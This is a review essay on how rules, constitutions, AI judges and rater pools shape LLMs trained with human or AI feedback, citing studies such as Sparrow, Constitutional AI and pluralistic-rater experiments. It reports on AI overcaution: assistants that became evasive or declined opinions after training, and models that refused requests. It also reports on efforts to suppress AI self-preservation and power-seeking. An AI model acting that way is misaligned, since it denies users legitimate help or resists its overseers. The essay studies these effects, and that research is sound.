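*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions and can search the web for evidence. DeepMind broke the goal of a helpful, correct and harmless assistant into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice", so that raters would have less to interpret. A rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies without judging them against the rules.

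The two kinds of judgment were used to train two kinds of reward model. One predicted which reply raters would prefer. The other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores.

When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a given rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. For most rules, Sparrow did much better than the same language model guided only by a handwritten prompt. The 8% also depends on a step after training, in which Sparrow drafts eight replies and sends the one that the reward models score highest. Training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being, and the chatbot often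 found web pages that supported rule-breaking answers. The researchers add that many of the raters who compared replies had never worked on the rules task, so these raters may have rewarded violations without knowing it.

In an ablation, the researchers trained versions of the chatbot with different rewards and different training conversations. With the preference reward alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the chatbot broke rules more often. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training data, and doing both gave the lowest rate. The experiment varied whether training used rule judgments, but not how the rules were worded.

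The researchers compared the specific rules with one general rule against "statements that could be considered harmful". They collected 1,078 conversations with the untrained chatbot. Raters targeted a specific rule in half of them and the general rule in the other half. Two raters then judged every conversation against every rule. Their agreement on the general rule, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.53 when the researchers combined the specific judgments into a single answer to whether any rule had been broken. The conversations were the same in both cases, so the way of asking about harm changed how consistent the labels were.

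Specific rules also led raters to problems they would otherwise have missed. Raters who targeted the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice from the chatbot, even though their instructions listed giving such advice as an example of harm. The researchers also found that a classifier told which rule to check detected violations better than a general safety classifier, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. Both classifiers learned from the same rule-by-rule labels, so this gain came from the classifier's design, not from asking raters a different question.

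Splitting harm into specific rules can leave some harms out. In 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule, raters found harms that none of the specific rules covered. Raters also judge one conversation at a time, so they can't see a bias that appears only across many answers. On a test of social stereotypes, where 0 means balanced answers and 1 means always favoring the stereotype, the score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it. The researchers' analysis suggests that much of the increase occurred because the trained model was less willing to say it didn't know. Overall bias can increase this way without any single answer breaking the written rule against stereotypes.

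### Labeling the same replies twice

The Sparrow comparison changes two things at once, because raters who judge several narrow rules also spend more time on each conversation than raters who answer one broad question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the raters and the replies the same and changed only the task. They took 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. In one task, students rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of the two replies or said neither was better. Each student did both tasks on the same material at different times, and two students labeled each comparison.

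The instructions told students to rate "quality" without defining it, because the researchers wanted to see students' own interpretations. The study therefore shows how much the form of the task matters when guidelines leave room for judgment. To compare the tasks, the researchers converted each pair of separate ratings into a preference.

| Labels compared | Same choice | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
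| Two students, both rating replies separately | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing between replies | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student, across the two tasks | 60% | 0.50 |

Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Neither task produced clearly better agreement, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Students also disagreed about different replies in the two tasks. How much they disagreed on a comparison in one task had a correlation of only 0.2 with how much they disagreed on it in the other, and the overlap between the most disputed items was 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends mostly on the task and on who does it.

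That conclusion may be too strong. No student did the same task twice, so it is unclear how much of the 40% of changed answers came from the new format rather than ordinary inconsistency. With only two students per item, a disagreement may also reflect one student's mistake, which would lower the correlation even if some items were hard for everyone.

The researchers also had several small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, label the same comparisons by choosing the reply to which they assigned the higher probability. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed with the students less than the students agreed with one another. Automatic labelers can therefore agree closely on labels that people would not give.

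The study shows that labels can differ when the task changes. Nobody trained a model on either set of labels, so the study does not show whether the difference would persist through reward modeling and preference optimization.

### The experiment these studies leave out

To test this directly, a developer would randomly assign raters to one of two versions of the guidelines, have them label the same replies, and train one model on each set of labels. A third group using the first version again would show how much the results vary when the wording stays the same. None of the Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind papers includes such a test, and Dsouza and Kovatchev study only the labels, not models trained on them.

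The two steps therefore rest on separate evidence. For the first, Sparrow's two ways of asking about harm gave labels of different consistency. For the second, Movva and colleagues flipped labels and Bhalla and colleagues planted traits, and both changes affected the models trained on the resulting data. Together these results make it likely that a clear change in the guidelines can affect the finished assistant. They don't show how large the effect would be, because neither study that retrained a model used labels from real raters working under two wordings.

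Cost is one reason not to test two wordings of the instructions on human raters. A second version of InstructGPT's guidelines would have meant paying contractors to rank all the replies again. *Constitutional AI* used a language model to label 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and kept human labels only for helpfulness. One reason Bai and colleagues give is that they could change the training objective without collecting new human labels. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI also had a language model check replies against short written statements, and Chang and colleagues at Amazon commissioned no new human annotation for their 2026 recipe. When a model reads the instructions, a developer can relabel a whole dataset under two wordings and compare the resulting assistants.

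## Do the principles given to an AI judge change the trained model?

An AI judge labels a comparison by answering a multiple-choice question. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works at Anthropic. A language model reads a few worked examples, a user's message, one written principle and two candidate replies, (A) and (B). The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record how much probability the model gives to each option. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to one and train a reward model to reproduce them. The label can therefore be a split such as 70 to 30, whereas a human rater usually picks one side.

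For each comparison, the researchers draw one principle at random from the set. Anthropic had found that this gave more robust reward models than using the same principle for every label. The random draw also limits the influence of any one principle. In a set of 50, each is used for about 2% of comparisons, so adding one principle to a long constitution changes few of the labels.

*Constitutional AI* also had the judge reason step by step before giving its harmlessness labels, then limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Even the judge's most confident labels are therefore no stronger than the 60-to-40 preference for warm replies in the earlier example, so the strength of the resulting trait depends heavily on β.

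An AI judge makes it affordable to change only the principles while keeping the prompts, replies, judge and training settings the same. The results are also relevant to real products, because AI labels can replace human ones with little loss of quality. Lyu cites Lee and colleagues, who found that feedback from an off-the-shelf model gave results similar to human feedback on summarization and dialogue.

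### Twenty specific principles or one general one

Kundu and colleagues wanted to discourage five traits in an assistant's replies: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They wrote four principles for each trait, generated questions that invite it, and had a 175-billion-parameter judge label pairs of replies. They then had the judge relabel the same questions and replies under one general idea, doing what is best for humanity, expressed in one of nine wordings such as "Which response from the AI assistant is less existentially risky for the human race?" The reward models trained on the two sets of labels differed only in the principles the judge was given.

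The researchers tested both reward models on questions about nine related traits, counting how often the harmless answer got the higher score. On some traits, the general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones. It did worst on statements about an AI's identity, favoring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. For ordinary harmful content, the general principle gave the more accurate reward model, as measured on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed which reply was more harmless. Since only the principles had changed, they caused both differences.

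The effect also depended on the size of the reward model. Reward models with 52 billion parameters or fewer performed poorly on most of the nine traits after training on the same general-principle labels that worked at 175 billion. Changing the wording of the principles can therefore change the labels without changing a model too small to learn the distinction.

Kundu and colleagues then trained three assistants from the same starting point on the same prompts. The first learned only from a reward model based on the general principle. The second's reward model also used human comparisons about helpfulness, and the third's combined the same kind of helpfulness data with the original *Constitutional AI* principles. Crowdworkers found the second assistant about as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless. The second also expressed less desire for power or survival than the third. These differences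 can't be attributed to the principles alone, because the second and third assistants' reward models were also trained on different harm-related prompts and on replies from models of different sizes.

As a side effect, the two assistants trained on the general principle declined to take a position on nearly every question about their opinions, including whether they would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country". None of the principle's nine wordings mentions politics, but several favor replies in which the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests, and the reward model may have learned to reward any denial of a preference. The assistant trained without helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 training steps and kept referring users to human experts, much like Anthropic's early assistant that recommended therapy.

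### A constitution drafted by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test of complete assistants. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Removing duplicates and nonsense left 275 statements. The researchers sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other, which scores 0.72, falls just short. They rewrote the statements that passed as instructions beginning "Choose the response that" and kept 95 ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models.

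The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described wanted behavior more often than unwanted behavior. Huang and colleagues trained one assistant on each constitution, using the same pretraining data, human helpfulness data, prompts, settings and random seed.

The assistants' abilities were almost identical. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard one 72.4%. On grade-school math, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test whose questions don't give enough information to answer them. The difference was largest for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis.

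Neither model leaned further left or right in American politics than the other. But the public model's answers matched every political group's survey answers less well, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think it declined political questions more often. It could be more forthcoming on factual questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

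Human raters found no reliable difference in helpfulness. The models differed by a barely significant 22 Elo points on harm, but the scores are labeled harmlessness in the paper's text and harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model did better.

Each constitution was used in only one training run, so chance may account for part of these differences. Agreement across nine categories of bias adds less support than it seems to, because all nine scores come from the same two models. The experiment may also have understated the effect the public's rules could have, because both models trained on the same prompts, which were written to provoke harmful replies. Such prompts seldom lead to two replies that differ in accessibility, so a principle about accessibility would affect few labels. Huang and colleagues say that prompts tailored to the public constitution might have worked better.

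### Longer instructions and lower scores

If wording can change a model's manner, more detailed wording might give better control. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this for general quality. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and had Llama 3.1 70B score replies from 0 to 9 under six different prompts. For each prompt, they turned the scores into preference pairs and trained the model with DPO, keeping the instructions and the number of pairs the same. The table gives average scores across a set of standard benchmarks.

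| How the judge scored replies | Written guidelines | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | None | 34.03 |
| One reply at a time | None | 43.45 |
| Two replies together | None | 41.47 |
| Two together, with an explanation | None | 41.75 |
| Two together | General | 41.30 |
| Two together, with an explanation | General | 41.23 |
| Two together, with an explanation | Detailed, written for each task | 40.33 |

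The simplest prompt beat the most detailed by 3.12 points, but part of that gap comes from the question format, which was scoring one reply instead of two. Among the prompts with two replies, general guidelines changed the average by only 0.17 points without an explanation and 0.52 with one. Detailed guidelines lowered it by a further 0.9. He and colleagues suspect that a checklist narrows what the judge considers. Training on labels from any of the prompts raised the score by at least 6.3 points, so most of the benefit came from the judge's unguided assessment of quality.

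The researchers also varied the other parts of the dataset separately. Choosing instructions for which different models' replies scored similarly added 1.07 points, choosing better response pairs added 2.46, and improving the annotation method added 1.78. The best pairs had two high-scoring replies with a moderate gap between their scores.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a reply is good, so they could miss a change in tone. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (2024) compared constitutions for medical conversations on more specific qualities. Participants preferred the conversations based on a detailed set of best practices when judging how well they built a relationship, handled decisions and responded to emotions. They saw no clear difference in how well the conversations gathered or provided information. The detailed constitution did worse at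 helping patients follow a treatment than either an empty constitution or one with little about doctors' conduct. Many participants also disliked wordy or overly emotional replies, even when they rated them as more empathetic. Detailed principles can therefore change a model's manner as intended without making people like the result more.

### Answers rewritten under four moral theories

*Constitutional AI* also uses principles before any judge compares replies. A model critiques an answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the assistant then trains on the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this stage to compare four constitutions. Three came from moral philosophy: consequentialism (judging actions by their outcomes), deontology (giving priority to duties and rules),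 and virtue ethics (focusing on good character). The fourth made the assistant subordinate to human authority.

The experiment started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, trained to be helpful but not safe. Hermes 3, a 405-billion-parameter model with little safety training, rewrote its answers to the same prompts under each constitution. Each of the four assistants trained on 1,000 examples, half about helpfulness and half about safety. The starting model gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of the prompts in a standard test of harmful requests. All four constitutions made the model much safer. The virtue-ethics model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe.

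The researchers also asked each model whether it would make statements typical of the different outlooks. The consequentialist model agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with rule-based ones, and the deontological model did the opposite. The other two results were less clear because the starting model already tended to agree with virtue ethics, and the subordinate model hedged so much that it seldom endorsed deference outright.

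This pattern largely persisted when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Models trained on these narrow sets also responded more safely to other kinds of harmful requests, so the constitution's effect extended beyond the subjects in its examples. Principles have more influence at this stage than through labels because they can shape every word the model imitates. A model's agreement with a statement about ethics doesn't show that it would act on that statement in a difficult case.

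### What the principles leave to the judge

Principles that call for different behavior, such as the four moral theories, can produce different models. Different ways of stating the same idea seem to matter less. *EigenBench* (2025) ranks models by how well they fit a constitution, and its rankings barely changed across five separately written constitutions for conservatism. A model's score varied with a standard deviation of at most 16 Elo points, a gap at which the higher-rated model would win about 52% of direct comparisons. This test involved evaluation but no training, though it suggests that judges often respond more to the idea behind a principle than to its exact wording.

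A constitution can't settle every comparison. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three cases: the principles agree on the better reply, they conflict, or none favors either reply. In the last two, the judge has discretion, and its own leanings decide the label. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites findings from that research that a large share of alignment data falls into these two cases, and that annotators disagree even where the principles agree.

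In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in a real document. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, gave them to twelve models from four companies, and measured how strongly each answer favored either value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. All five models broke the specification on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another.

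Some of these cases exposed contradictions in the specification. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts risky information, so a model breaks one of these rules whether it answers or refuses a request that could serve either research or harm. Other cases showed that the specification lacked detail. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The compliance check passed both kinds of reply, so a judge instructed to check only compliance would have no reason to reward the more useful one.

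Three judges, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also interpreted the specification differently. They marked 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of the same 5,000 replies as problematic and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42). When one user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted the reply because it contained no false statements, while Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out established science. If each judge had labeled training data, the same specification could have produced one assistant that writes such a curriculum and another that refuses. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on these judgments, so the size of that effect is unknown.

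A single judge is also inconsistent. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had several models apply the same principles to the same comparisons. When the principle was considered relevant in both judgments, two different models agreed on the better reply 73% of the time, and a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Changing the judge therefore added about eight points of disagreement to the 19 found within a single model, so some of what looks like a judge's disposition is ordinary inconsistency.

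The way a judge combines principles matters too. A language model that read all the principles in one fixed list agreed with a majority vote among them only 73% of the time. Rewriting vague principles using examples raised agreement to 78%. A general principle leaves even more to the judge's interpretation. Kundu and colleagues warn that the meaning of "good for humanity" depends on the judge's pretraining data and probably varies with language and era.

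### When the judge's bias gets into the labels

AI judges have preferences that their principles don't mention. Lyu cites research in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. In the same research, language-model judges favored longer replies, replies in certain positions and their own output. A developer can reduce the position effect by showing the judge each pair of replies in both orders. A preference for length is harder to remove. Unless the principles counter it, it can affect every label, while a single principle in a long set affects only a few. Lyu also cites work in which judges of harmfulness did little better than chance on unfamiliar red-teaming prompts.

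A judge's labels can pass on its traits even when the labeled text has nothing to do with those traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a preference for a particular animal and had it choose among number sequences written by a neutral model. Training the neutral model on those choices made it name that animal as its favorite more often, and training it on the reversed labels made it do so less often. Since the neutral model had written all the sequences, the preference came from the labels.

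The experiment used two copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. The researchers chose the pairs with a scoring rule designed to bring out the judge's bias, which ordinary labeling would not do. The result shows that such transfer is possible, but not that it is common in commercial training. Still, checking the principles and reading the replies can miss a trait that the judge has added.

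## Does it matter who the raters are?

Human raters have leanings too, and a developer who hires raters decides whose leanings enter the labels. Suppose one group of raters picks the warmer of two replies 60% of the time and another group has no preference. A pool split equally between the two groups picks the warmer reply 55% of the time. By the earlier calculation, adding the second group lowers the ideal model's share of warm replies from 98% to 88% at a penalty strength β of 0.1, but only from 60% to 55% at β = 1. The rater pool could therefore change a model a lot or very little, depending on how much real groups differ and how much of that difference survives training.

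### One model for each group of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both steps in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read five chatbot responses and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs. The researchers drew each participant's responses at random from the same collection, so a group's harsher ratings can't come from seeing worse responses.

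Men were less likely than women to call a response toxic. Conservatives and Black participants were more likely than liberals and White participants, respectively, to call a response emotionally aware, which the survey defined as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. The paper's summary gives these gaps as percentages, such as men rating responses "18% less toxic", but the percentages are differences in odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving a response the higher of two toxicity ratings, a comparable man has about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a liberal corresponds to about 56% for a comparable conservative, and a 50% chance for a White participant corresponds to about 59% for a comparable Black participant. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

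The researchers then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They repeated every comparison on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether each one showed emotional awareness.

| Groups compared | Quality rated and scored | Difference in the ratings | Difference in the trained models |
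|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 18% lower | 0.035 less toxic with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds of a higher rating were 27% higher | 0.049 more aware with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' odds of a higher rating were 44% higher | 0.046 more aware with White participants' ratings |

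All three differences between models were statistically significant. In each of the last two, GPT-4o-mini rated roughly five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware for one model than for the other. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, so the gap between the women's and men's models is about a seventh of that effect. The same training raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, so the gap between the liberal and conservative models is more than half of that effect. The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

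The group differences also appeared only in the quality that the participants had rated. Women's and men's toxicity ratings produced models with about the same emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings were about equally toxic. Yet training on one quality also improved the other, whichever group supplied the ratings. Models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, nearly as much as models trained on emotional awareness directly. A group difference in the unrated quality could be too small for the test to detect.

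### What the emotional-awareness scores measure

Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. In all three comparisons, the group that judged the responses more harshly produced the model with the better score. Ali and colleagues attribute the shifts to fundamental differences in how the groups evaluate harm and emotional quality. Another possibility is that the groups use the scale differently. A group that finds most responses emotionally aware may separate the good ones from the bad ones less sharply, which leaves the model less to learn from. Higher scores alone would not have this effect, because if every member of a group added one point to every score, the order of the responses and the preferences DPO learns from would stay the same. For higher scores to matter, they would have to blur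 that order, for example by pushing many responses to the top of the scale, or the training pairs would have to mix scores from different people.

A larger problem is that GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to some participants' standards than to others'. If Black participants recognize emotional awareness in replies that GPT-4o-mini scores low, a model that accurately learned their preferences would score lower for that reason. The study's result shows that different raters produce different models, but not that Black or conservative raters produce less emotionally aware ones, because nobody asked the groups to judge the finished models. Recruiting people to do this is feasible. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation of 28 models with 23,404 paid participants from 22 demographic groups in Britain and the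 United States.

To check GPT-4o-mini, the researchers had two people assess 50 answers and found 85% agreement. The remaining disagreement, about 15%, is three times the five-point gap between the models. Scoring errors cancel out if they affect both models equally, but not if they depend on a style that one group prefers.

All the prompts concerned gender, which probably makes differences between women and men larger than they would be for prompts about cooking or computer code. Participants rated responses from only one model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, which has no safety filtering. For some responses, the researchers instructed it to answer as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. The seven models they trained were also uncensored versions or versions altered to remove refusals, and training could reduce their toxicity much more than it could a commercial assistant's. A company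 that changed its rater pool might see a smaller gap.

Chance is harder to rule out. The consistent results across seven models suggest that the effect doesn't depend on the choice of model, but all seven learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison with White participants rests on at most 690 ratings from each group. If the Black participants in this sample happened to be unusually generous, every model would reflect that. The researchers could have trained models on two random samples of White participants and measured how far those models differed. A group difference no larger than that would be weak evidence that the groups themselves differ.

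### Which groups disagree depends on the task

Other researchers have measured differences between raters without training models on their ratings. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had raters in India and the United States judge the safety of a chatbot's last reply in 990 conversations. They collected 40 ratings for each of 24 safety questions per conversation, instead of the typical three to five. In about a quarter of the conversations, the 40 raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A small panel would often miss such a split, since three raters picked at random from an evenly divided group all agree about a quarter of the time.

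Disagreement among raters followed their backgrounds. American raters agreed with one another more than they agreed with Indian raters. Women's ratings were much like one another's and significantly different from men's, while men varied more among themselves. The study recruited raters from two pools, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

High agreement within a group does not by itself show that the group has its own view, because everyone might agree on an easy question. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore divide one kind of agreement by another:

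group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value near 1 means that group membership predicts little about how someone rates. If women agree with one another at 0.5 and with men at 0.4, the value is 1.25, which suggests that women share a view. To test whether such a value could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counted how often a random group scored as high. They applied the method to ratings of the safety of 350 chatbot conversations and the offensiveness of 4,554 social media comments. In both sets, they found groups with significantly different views.

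Ali and colleagues published only the first half of this ratio, the agreement within each group. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was low, at 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Without the agreement between women and men, we can't tell whether two women were any more likely to agree than a woman and a man. A group can differ from another on average even when its members disagree with one another almost as much as people in the whole population do.

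Which groups of raters differ in their ratings also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judgments of a text's sentiment differed by race but not by gender. They cite another in which safety ratings hardly differed by race or gender alone but did differ between combinations of the two, such as women of one race and men of another. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the dataset for a system that predicts different groups' ratings. A developer who balances the rater pool by gender may therefore miss differences between other groups that matter for another task.

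Raters with different training and experience also disagree. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares highly educated in-house annotators, who had gone through several rounds of training, with members of the public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of responses, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call the two responses equal. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the rest, one group preferred a response and the other called the two equal. This suggests that swapping one group for the other would reverse few labels on questions like these. The test doesn't show how often two groups of trained annotators would have disagreed.

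Movva and colleagues found that PRISM and LMArena differ over informal tone, but this is weaker evidence because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. LMArena's voters also choose to take part, as do the users whose clicks some companies collect as feedback.

### Whose views a finished model matches

Researchers can also start from the finished model and look for the people it most resembles. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made this approach well known with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers to opinion-survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The models in that study are several generations old, so it is now useful mainly for its method. A model can match a group poorly because it declines to give opinions, as probably happened with Huang and colleagues' assistant trained on the public's constitution,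 or because it gives contrary ones.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) measures which human raters a model's content moderation judgments come closest to. When the researchers profiled models on three of the datasets, the closest of ten groups was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and the furthest was men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. That ranking was stable across models, but it varied from model to model when the researchers profiled the models on the same dataset that supplied the human raters.

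Neither kind of comparison shows why a model resembles one group. That group may have supplied the labels, its writing may make up much of the pretraining text, or the developer's guidelines may happen to fit its views. Only a controlled ablation of the raters, like Ali and colleagues', can separate these explanations.

### Labels without a preference behind them

All of these studies treat a rating as a sign of what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't show this. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question often changed between interviews, as if they had no opinion and had answered to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three main kinds of unstable rating: non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference; constructed preferences, which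 the rater makes up on the spot from whatever stands out; and measurement artifacts, where the task has misled the rater. Genuine preferences can also shift a little while people are still making up their minds.

Their examples come from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to nearly the same request worded differently. The researchers had only three pairs of requests that they treated as equivalent, and one researcher chose them. Within those pairs, 71% of the scores differed by 15 points or less and 17% by more than 30.

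The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is uncertain. In the paper's main analysis, 20% of similar pairs differ by at least 15 points, but in an appendix that uses the same cut-offs, 55% do. Aroyo and colleagues also found instability when they repeated their study four months later with 19 of the same raters. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, which is few among the thousands of answers each rater gave, but one did so 3,199 times.

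Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent raters affect the majority label. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores, so a low ratio means a more consistent rater. People with a low ratio rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than people with a high one. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

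The filtering set aside the half of the raters with the higher ratios, not just a few careless people. The researchers also took the majority from samples of five raters, so a close vote could change by luck. In the appendix, keeping only the consistent half flipped 17 requests and keeping only the inconsistent half flipped 11, so some of the flips may come simply from splitting the pool. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half as much.

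A high ratio may reflect close reading rather than inconsistency. Suppose one person scores every request about animal cruelty at 80, while another gives 20 to a mild request and 95 to a graphic one. The second person gets the higher ratio because their scores vary more within the theme. Filtering on this ratio could favor raters who judge the subject over raters who judge the particular request. That would also explain why the "consistent" half is stricter. An assistant trained on that half's labels might refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

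### What unstable labels do to differences between groups

Random answers shrink differences between groups. In the earlier example, one group prefers the warmer reply 60% of the time and another has no preference. If a fifth of all labels were coin flips, the first group's rate would fall to 58%, the second's would stay at 50%, and the gap would shrink from ten points to eight. If unstable labels are equally common in every group, the real differences between women and men or liberals and conservatives may be larger than the measured ones. In a small sample, random answers also create gaps by chance, which makes the missing comparison between two random samples of one group more important.

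Less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more permissive, so inconsistency could create a false difference between groups if one group were less consistent than another. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 raters. Filtering for consistency would therefore not obviously remove one demographic group more than another, and a developer can't improve consistency by recruiting from particular groups. The share of stricter, more consistent raters in a pool may matter as much as its share of women or conservatives, but developers can't see it when hiring. Ali and colleagues can't determine how rater consistency affected their results, because each participant rated only five responses and they had no repeated ratings to compare.

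Consistency checks also don't detect when two groups use the same word for different things. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. If Black and White participants understood "emotional awareness" differently, the gap between their ratings would reflect their interpretations of the question as well as their values. In that case, a clearer definition would be a better remedy than a different mix of raters.

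Raters' mood and attention while they work may matter as well as their background. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that both may change what raters reward, and that training could then amplify the change. This is a hypothesis so far, with no measured effect on a model. If it is right, the same people could produce different labels at the end of a long shift, and a demographically balanced pool would not prevent it.

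Whether a developer should drop unstable raters depends partly on why it wanted a diverse pool. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two reasons. Raters may provide evidence about what a community thinks. A representative sample is then the default way to collect that evidence, and an answer with no opinion behind it is poor evidence. Raters may also have authority, which makes including people from each group a matter of fairness in its own right. On that view, removing people because their answers vary takes away their say, even if the reward model becomes more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, so they leave open whether filtering would make it more accurate.

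## Does the form of the question put to raters matter?

A developer who has hired raters and written guidelines must also decide how the raters will judge answers. Raters can score each answer separately or choose between two, use a scale with two steps or seven, and have three minutes per answer or unlimited time. When raters disagree about an answer, the developer also needs a rule for turning their verdicts into training labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that scoring and choosing often produce different verdicts, and other researchers have trained models on both kinds of label.

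### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

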